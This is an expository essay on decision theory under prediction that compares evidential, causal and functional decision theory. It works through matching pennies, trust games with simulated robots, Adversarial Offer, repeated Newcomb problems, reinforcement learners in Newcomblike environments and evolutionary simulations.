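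In matching pennies, the agent and the predictor each show heads or tails. The predictor wins a dollar from the agent if the coins match and pays the agent a dollar if they differ. An agent that shows each side half the time at random breaks even on average, even if the predictor knows it is mixing this way. In games like this, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each side can guarantee itself the game's "value" by mixing, according to John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Conitzer notes that the best strategy to commit to in such games is also the one that protects best against the worst case, so committing first neither helps nor hurts.

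If the predictor foresees each act, the agent loses a dollar every round, even if it randomizes. If the predictor is right with probability r, the agent averages (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r dollars a round, so it loses an average of 20 cents a round even when the predictor is only 60% reliable. The theorem about leaders doesn't rule out these losses, because it assumes that the follower sees only the leader's strategy.

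An agent whose acts the predictor foresees perfectly can get at most

max over acts A of u(A, the predictor's best response to A)

When the predictor foresees its choice, the agent gets either 2 or 3 in the first game, depending on how it acts, so its best return is 3. In matching pennies it loses $1 whichever act it chooses. Without a forecast, the agent would get 2 in the first game and nothing in matching pennies, so being predicted gains it 1 in the first game and loses it $1 in matching pennies. When the predictor is perfect, evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by these same returns, but it cannot recommend a way to avoid the loss in matching pennies because no act does so.

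A predictable agent can lose through what its own words reveal, as well as through a forecast. In Weatherson's game of coins and signals, Demon scores 1 for guessing correctly how the coin landed and 0 for guessing wrong. An evidentialist's words reveal how the coin landed, so Demon averages 1 against it. A follower of Gallow's theory always says "Up", so Demon averages only one half, and the follower ends up much richer than the evidentialist.

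### Trust and threats

Being predicted can also help both sides. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) discusses AI agents, whose behaviour others may be able to predict by running a copy. In its main example, Bob asks Alice to lend him $100,000, and a robot will act on his behalf. If Alice lends the money, the robot can either cooperate, which earns each of them $20,000, or defect and steal the $100,000. If she refuses, nobody gains anything. Once Bob has the money, he gains more if the robot defects, so Alice refuses.

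Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate Bob's robot first. If the simulation reveals what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which both Alice and Bob gain. With these payoffs, Alice simulates the robot 80% of the time and otherwise trusts it, while the robot defects 2% of the time. Alice averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

The benefit disappears if the simulation reveals only the robot's probabilities. Bob can then submit a robot that cooperates five times in six. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, trusting this robot is worth

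5/6 × $20,000 − 1/6 × $100,000 = $0

to her, so she is still just willing to lend, but she can't recover the $2,000. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and she walks out as before. In the first game, the agent did best when the predictor saw only its strategy. Bob would be better off if Alice could see the act itself, because he is always tempted to make his robot a little less honest.

Kovařík and colleagues show that giving Alice a cautious alternative can restore the benefit. Suppose she can also trust Bob partially, so that each gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates and it can steal only $25,000 if it defects. Alice prefers partial trust if the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time. Partial trust is worse for Bob, so he doesn't lower the robot's cooperation rate below that level. In equilibrium, 8% of the time he also submits a robot that always defects, which gives Alice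 a reason to keep checking. She averages about $3,400 and he about $17,200.

Threats work similarly. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* turns Bomb into a story about ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it, but loses out if the company refuses, so it attacks only companies it expects to pay. Being predictable therefore hurts a company that would pay. It helps a company that would refuse, because the extortionist almost never attacks it, though the company suffers a large loss when the extortionist makes a mistake.

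### Selling boxes to a causalist

An agent that knows its choices are predictable would rather not play matching pennies. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar game, Adversarial Offer, that a causal decision theorist will choose to play. A buyer may take one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe that her prediction is 75% reliable.

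Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money only if the seller was wrong. The expected return on buying is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

In 1,000 sales, the seller collects $1,000 and on average gives away $750. EDT recommends declining, which costs nothing.

For CDT, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would take the first and the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would take neither. These add up to 1. The first box contains money if the seller predicted the second box or neither, and the same holds the other way round:

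P(money in first box) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in second box) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. Buying the box with that probability has a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, compared with zero for declining. Under CDT, the buyer should therefore buy a box, whatever he believes about the forecast. Once he has paid, he will think the box is 75% likely to be empty and so worth only 75 cents.

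As with the coin that Death cannot predict, a causalist can't excuse this loss by saying he had no opportunity to do better. At least one box always contains money, so a buyer who finds his box empty would have gained $2 by buying the other. He could also have kept his dollar by walking away.

The causalist can also taunt the evidentialist. When she declines, both boxes contain $3 at least 75% of the time, so buying either one would have earned her at least $1.25 on average. Someone who buys a box misses out on only 25 cents by not declining, so Chloe's last proposal, which compares what each choice misses out on, favours buying a given box over declining. But the evidentialist can reply that people who try to collect the $1.25 lose money.

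### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case into a Dutch book, a series of deals that a person accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will pay this fee, and he cannot commit on Monday to declining the boxes on Tuesday.

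A causalist knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He treats that choice like any other uncertain event because he isn't making it yet, and he expects to lose 25 cents on it. CDT therefore recommends paying the 20 cents, even though he could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

Eva, the evidentialist in Wells's Newcomb Coin Toss, also pays to avoid a choice that she expects to make badly by her present standards. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the causalist's case is worse. Evidentialists change their minds in games with two transparent boxes because they see what the boxes contain, and causalists change their minds about Newcomb's problem because the predictor has made its forecast. But the buyer learns nothing and loses no influence over anything between Monday and Tuesday, and changes their mind only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

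*Frustration and Delay* uses a similar difference to construct a case in which an agent following CDT turns down free money. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000. The agent may take either box now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A brain scan has already determined which box the agent will eventually take. An agent following CDT declines the $1,000, so it foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer and gains nothing in return.

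### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, so she can profit even from a causalist who might deny that anyone could predict him well. If she is right 55% of the time about which box he will take, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. A buyer who thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box values each at $1.05, so he pays $1 for one and loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. They add that someone who knew the code of a deterministic computer program could predict it perfectly, and that it would be strange if no such program could follow CDT.

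A buyer with a coin that the seller can't predict would do better, gaining 50 cents on average if the seller filled one box. However, under CDT, tossing the coin is never strictly better than taking the box that looks better. The seller could also empty both boxes on seeing the buyer toss a coin. The buyer would then lose about $1 by randomising, so he would go back to choosing a box himself.

Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* argues against Oesterheld and Conitzer's practice of judging CDT by what the buyer believes before he deliberates. On the version of CDT Schwarz prefers, an act must maximise expected utility at the time of choice. Buying either box fails this test, since a buyer who is sure of taking one box would rather have the other. Declining fails too, since both boxes would then probably be full. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller cannot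 foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, does better than the evidentialist, and has no reason to pay on Monday.

Being undecided is not stable if the seller can also foresee how the buyer will break the tie, as with Death and the coin. Schwarz says declining still seems better than buying, though he can understand someone who thinks rationality then neither permits nor forbids any of the options. In that case, he sees nothing very wrong with paying 20 cents to stop oneself from buying a box. He denies that CDT licenses the sure loss, because it does not license buying the box.

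Solomon suggests that causalists in related cases could instead protect themselves by being averse to risk. An undecided buyer in Adversarial Offer faces roughly even chances of gaining $2 and losing $1, and a cautious person might decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer is not averse to risk. A more reliable seller could also make a more tempting offer. At 90% reliability, she could put $9 in the boxes instead of $3, giving an undecided buyer what look like even chances of gaining $8 and losing $1. Buyers would still lose 10 cents on average.

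The most promising change to CDT that Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is giving up exact probabilities. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the distribution that makes it look worst. Neither box would then be worth buying. Two-boxing would still be right in Newcomb's problem, because it pays $1,000 more on every distribution. Under the same rule, the man in Damascus would buy the coin that Death cannot predict. But a buyer this pessimistic will also turn down good bets when his evidence is vague and nobody is trying to outguess him.

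On Tuesday, the buyer could instead follow the policy CDT would have chosen on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, because a policy of buying nothing is cheaper. But this approach doesn't help when there is only one decision to make, and it can make trivial choices matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Under this approach, the agent should one-box if the peppermint counts as its first decision, because a policy chosen on Thursday could still affect the prediction. Without the peppermint, its first decision would come after the scan, so it should two-box.

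A case of Gallow's that Schwarz discusses is harder to answer by appealing to indecision. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a $100 debt in the remaining one. If the agent has picked A, the payoffs are as follows:

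| | Forecast: keeps A | Forecast: swaps A for B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps A | $0 | −$100 |
| Swaps A for B | $40 | −$60 |

Swapping is $40 better in both columns, so CDT recommends it, and the same is true if the agent picked B or C. Causalists usually end up $60 poorer, while evidentialists keep their box and break even. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts a debt in the box that a causalist picks and nothing in the box that an evidentialist picks, so the set-up favours evidentialists. He grants that the causalist could have saved $60 by picking her final box at the start and keeping it, but she would then have wanted to swap that one too.

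## What changes when the rounds are really played one after another?

So far the long run has been imaginary, with each round isolated from the others. An agent that really plays many rounds will usually remember them, and the predictor may too.

### A predictor that goes by the record

Suppose the predictor relies only on a record of the agent's past choices. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box each round until the agent two-boxes, then leaves the box empty in every later round. Two-boxing for the first time therefore causes the later boxes to be empty, and a causal decision theorist has to count that loss.

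How much the loss matters depends on her discount factor, δ, which is the value to her today of a dollar in the next round. If her record is clean, one-boxing for ever is worth

1,000,000 + 1,000,000δ + 1,000,000δ² + … = 1,000,000 / (1 − δ)

If she two-boxes now, she gets $1,001,000. From then on she can do no better than collect the $1,000 in the transparent box each round, so two-boxing is worth

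1,001,000 + 1,000δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ, one-boxing is at least as good when

1,000,000 ≥ 1,001,000 − 1,000,000δ

or δ ≥ 0.001. She faces the same comparison in every later round, so she one-boxes for ever unless a dollar in the next round is worth less than a tenth of a cent to her now. With a discount factor of 0.9, one-boxing for ever is worth $10,000,000 and two-boxing $1,010,000.

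If she knows which round is last, she two-boxes in that round because no later box depends on that choice. In every earlier round, two-boxing would gain her $1,000 but cost her $1,000,000 one round later, so she one-boxes. Over ten rounds she collects $10,001,000.

A more forgiving predictor might fill the box with probability equal to the share of past rounds in which she one-boxed. Near the end of a series of 10,000 rounds, two-boxing once lowers that probability by about 0.01 percentage points in each remaining round, which costs her about $100 a round. If she does not discount later winnings, she one-boxes in the first 9,990 rounds and two-boxes in the last ten.

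The record alone determines the probability that today's box is full, so the causalist's choice today gives her no further evidence about it. Under both EDT and CDT, she should one-box for the sake of later rounds. One-boxing in any of these cases therefore doesn't mean she has adopted EDT.

She would two-box in every round if the predictor also foresaw each choice and filled a box only when it expected her to one-box in that round. It would know that she will two-box in the last round, so it would leave that box empty. Two-boxing in the round before would then not reduce her later winnings, so she would two-box there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. She would collect $10,000 over ten rounds.

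Game theorists know this pattern from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) follows Lewis in modelling Newcomb's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with one-boxing as cooperation. He concludes that one should take both boxes in a single game and one box if the game is repeated an indefinite number of times. He thinks both answers can seem plausible because Nozick's description doesn't specify whether the game is repeated. This may explain why some people are drawn to one-boxing, but it is not a reply to evidentialists, who recommend one-boxing even in a single game.

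### Doing what has worked well

The causalist knew the predictor's rule. An agent without that knowledge could instead repeat whatever actions have been followed by good results, a pattern psychologists call the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues that an agent that learns this way ends up choosing as EDT recommends.

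The argument is short. The agent keeps an average of the returns that have followed each act, usually chooses the act with the higher average, and sometimes tries the other. Suppose the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed reliability. By the law of large numbers, the average for act A then approaches

Σ P(K | A) · u(AK)

which is V(A). At 90% reliability, the agent's record of one-boxing settles near $900,000 and its record of two-boxing near $101,000, so it one-boxes. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove, but notes that people are often surprised to hear EDT described as doing what has worked well in the past.

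The argument fits an early experiment by Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. They applied reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards, to Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their unmodified algorithms arrived at the solution that maximises expected utility, the side of Nozick's dilemma that favours one-boxing.

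A causalist can object to how the agent keeps its records. Suppose the host opens both boxes after every round. The agent could then write down what each act would have paid with those contents, and two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead every time. An agent that learned from this record would two-box. Learning by the law of effect agrees with EDT only because the agent records each return under the act it performed. Oesterheld points out that counterfactuals are untestable, and the causalist's record relies on them, since the agent performs only one act in each round. But few causalists would doubt that a one-boxer could have taken the extra $1,000.

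An agent that learns by the law of effect can also miss the benefit of a good record. Suppose the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last act, so it fills the box after one-boxing and leaves it empty after two-boxing. An agent that experiments by choosing at random will find the box full equally often whichever act it performs. If it credits each act only with the payoff of the same round, it will conclude that two-boxing is $1,000 better. To learn to one-box, it has to credit one-boxing with the full box in the next round.

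### When the predictor knows only the probabilities

Oesterheld's argument assumes that the predictor is as reliable about the agent's experiments as about its other choices. If the agent experiments by tossing a coin, the predictor may know the agent's probability of one-boxing without knowing how the coin will land. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners that face this kind of predictor. They consider this assumption more realistic for AI systems, which can act pseudo-randomly even when someone who has read their code knows the probabilities they use.

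Their example outside philosophy is a self-driving car. If the car chooses between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, and other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, careful driving may well look better than aggressive driving. Once drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them, and careful driving loses some of its advantage. The car's results on a given day therefore depend on how often it drives carefully, as well as on how it drives that day.

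In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent one contains 5. The probability that the predictor fills the opaque box equals the agent's probability of one-boxing.

| Agent's probability of one-boxing | Average return when it one-boxes | Average return when it two-boxes | Average return overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
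| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that estimates the value of each act compares the two middle columns and finds that two-boxing is better by 5, whatever it is currently doing. It therefore two-boxes more and more often, and its overall return falls from 10 towards 5. An agent that compared whole policies would use the last column and always one-box.

Bell and colleagues prove a theorem about learners that estimate the values of acts. The theorem assumes that the learner almost always chooses the act with the highest estimate in the long run, and that its estimates become accurate if its behaviour settles down. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that when an agent follows it, every act the agent might take is at least as good as the alternatives. Otherwise the learner's estimates would eventually show that another act was better, and it would move away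 from the policy. Several standard algorithms meet the accuracy condition if they never stop trying every act, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that responds continuously to their policy.

The theorem concerns where learning can end, and a ratifiable policy can be very poor. Bell and colleagues give an example with two acts, where p is the agent's probability of choosing the first:

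First act: 1 − 100(p − ½)²

Second act: −100(p − ½)²

The first act always returns 1 more than the second, so always choosing it is the only ratifiable policy, and that policy returns −24. Choosing the first act 50.5% of the time returns about 0.5. There is a steep penalty for departing from an even mixture, but it is the same for both acts, so a learner that compares acts never takes it into account.

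When several policies are ratifiable, the one a learner settles on can depend on where it starts. For example, a learner might play a coordination game against an opponent who follows the same policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. A learner that has settled on b gains nothing by trying a, because its opponent is also playing b.

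The conclusion about Newcomb's problem need not apply to an agent that stops experimenting. Bell and colleagues show that such an agent's final policy need only satisfy a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes are equally good. A policy that takes only one act meets this condition automatically. Suppose an agent tried two-boxing a few times when the predictor expected it to two-box, and recorded an average of 5. If it then switches to one-boxing and gets 10 every time, it may never try two-boxing again. It would then never learn that two-boxing would now pay 15, and it would end up richer for not knowing.

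### Learners that never settle

When the rewards vary continuously with the agent's policy, at least one ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death chooses a city with the same probabilities as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy, with an average return of 5.

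An ε-greedy learner, a common type, chooses the act with the best record except in a small share of rounds, when it experiments. It never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge. If it experiments in 1% of rounds and averages its whole record, it will spend about half its time in each city, because the city it favours soon has the worse record. But Death responds to what the learner is likely to do in the current round, so the learner survives only about 2% of the time.

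A softmax learner is more likely to choose acts with higher estimated values, and it favours the highest-valued act more strongly over time. Bell and colleagues tested one on an uneven version of Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two times in three. In simulations, the learner reliably found this policy if its preference for the highest-valued act strengthened slowly enough.

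Playing more rounds does not always help a learner settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed the three-act Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three acts equally often. The rewards push the learner away from that policy when it gets close. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that keeps experimenting will almost surely never converge on this problem.

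They conjecture that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. An agent that mostly plays rock usually faces rock, so paper begins to look better. Once it mostly plays paper, scissors begins to look better, and then rock again. In their simulations, an ε-greedy learner kept cycling, and each cycle took longer than the last.

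A learner that never settles can still do fairly well. The even mixture is ratifiable in this game, but it returns −3 on average, because wins and losses are equally common. An agent that always plays rock draws every time and gets 0. The cycling learner nearly always plays its current favourite, so it usually draws too. If it experiments in 1% of rounds, it loses only about 0.09 a round.

Bell and colleagues also consider a learner that cycles between acts while its behaviour in each round comes ever closer to a single act. Any acts whose long-run shares of the rounds stay above zero must be equally good when the agent always plays them. In their Newcomb problem, always one-boxing returns 10 and always two-boxing returns 5, so such a learner cannot settle into doing each in a fixed share of the rounds.

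Causalists might welcome these theorems, because testing for ratifiability in this sense means evaluating each act with the forecast held fixed. But Bell and colleagues treat the gap between ratifiable and optimal policies as a possible failure of the learners. A learner that ends up with 5 when it could have had 10 has followed its rule correctly, but causalists and their opponents disagree about whether the rule was a good one.

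### Choosing a policy by its worst case

One remedy is to evaluate policies directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of rational choice for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong in some respect. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them and otherwise keeps a set of unweighted hypotheses. It chooses the policy whose lowest expected value across that set is highest.

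In their Newcomb problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average return is therefore

10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

The expected return rises with p, the probability of one-boxing, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls with p when α is below 0.55. At 90% accuracy, always one-boxing returns an average of $9 and always two-boxing returns $2. With results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and the coordination game, where learners that assign values to acts can fail.

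However, the programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it one-boxed without having to learn anything. Because it had only one hypothesis, its worst case was the expected value under that hypothesis, and any agent that ranked policies by the formula above would also have one-boxed. Aryal and colleagues argued that a causalist would take both boxes and miss the larger reward, but they did not run one for comparison.

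Their other experiments had baselines but no predictor. In the most informative one, the agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 30% and 70%. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that their world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The table gives the median regret, which is how far an agent's expected total reward falls short of the best possible for an agent that knows which world it is in.

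| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In dangerous worlds, caution did as well as accurate beliefs and far better than badly mistaken beliefs, but it substantially reduced returns in safe worlds. These figures measure the value of pessimism to an agent that may be wrong about its surroundings. They don't provide evidence about how an agent should respond to being predicted.

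### Letting the types compete

Evolution is another kind of repetition. Individuals need not learn, but types that earn more leave more copies. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) match predictors at random with two types of player. One type takes its own predictability into account and one-boxes, and the other ignores it and two-boxes. The predictors can observe a player's type, and evolution favours the one-boxers. They show that this requires no unusual assumptions about causation, since a player's type causes both the forecast and the choice.

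*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates competition between followers of functional decision theory (FDT) and followers of CDT. In each generation the agents play 100 rounds. The program then copies 1% of them, favouring high earners, and removes 1%, favouring low earners. It also assigns a random type to another 0.1%.

In the first game, 10,000 agents meet in pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. A third always defect, as CDT recommends; a third always cooperate; and a third follow FDT. Each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is correct 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate only if the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation, they get an average payoff of 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and FDT agents later dominate the population. When the signal is correct 60% of the time or less,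 FDT agents always defect and spread no faster than the defectors.

FDT agents also won after starting out heavily outnumbered by defectors, but random mutation, not selection, first increased their numbers. At the start they were too rare to trust a friendly signal, so they defected and earned the same as everyone else. They began to cooperate and pull ahead only after mutation had gradually evened out the sizes of the two groups. Without mutation, the defectors kept their majority of about nine to one.

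The second game is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. One box holds either $10,000 or nothing, and the other holds $1,000. FDT agents, who leave the $1,000 when they see the $10,000, average $9,910 a round, while causalists average $1,100, and FDT agents quickly took over. When Topper drew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs.

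In the third game, each agent guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to two-thirds of the average guess. FDT agents assume that others like them will make the same guess. FDT agents eventually made up about 78% of the population and causalists 22%. But Topper had programmed the causalists to ignore other causalists when estimating the average, and concedes that this made their behaviour "rather shallow". CDT allows an agent to predict what other causalists will guess, so this result reflects the programming more than the theory.

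Topper left out evidentialists because EDT has problems and is unpopular. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore shows no advantage of FDT over EDT, which would also recommend cooperating with an opponent who is likely enough to make the same choice.

Topper hopes to settle the question of the transparent boxes "empirically", with a simulation. But the simulation rewards each type of agent for its average payoff over all rounds, and agents who leave the $1,000 were already known to do better on that measure. If agents instead reproduced according to how well they did compared with others who saw the same boxes, those who take everything would spread.

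A causalist can accept that selection favours one-boxers, just as she accepts that she would benefit from committing to one-boxing before the forecast. The simulations are good evidence about which dispositions would become common in a population that often met such predictors. But which dispositions spread depends on the predictors. If the population faced Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, which penalises would-be one-boxers, as often as the original problem, two-boxers would gradually spread.
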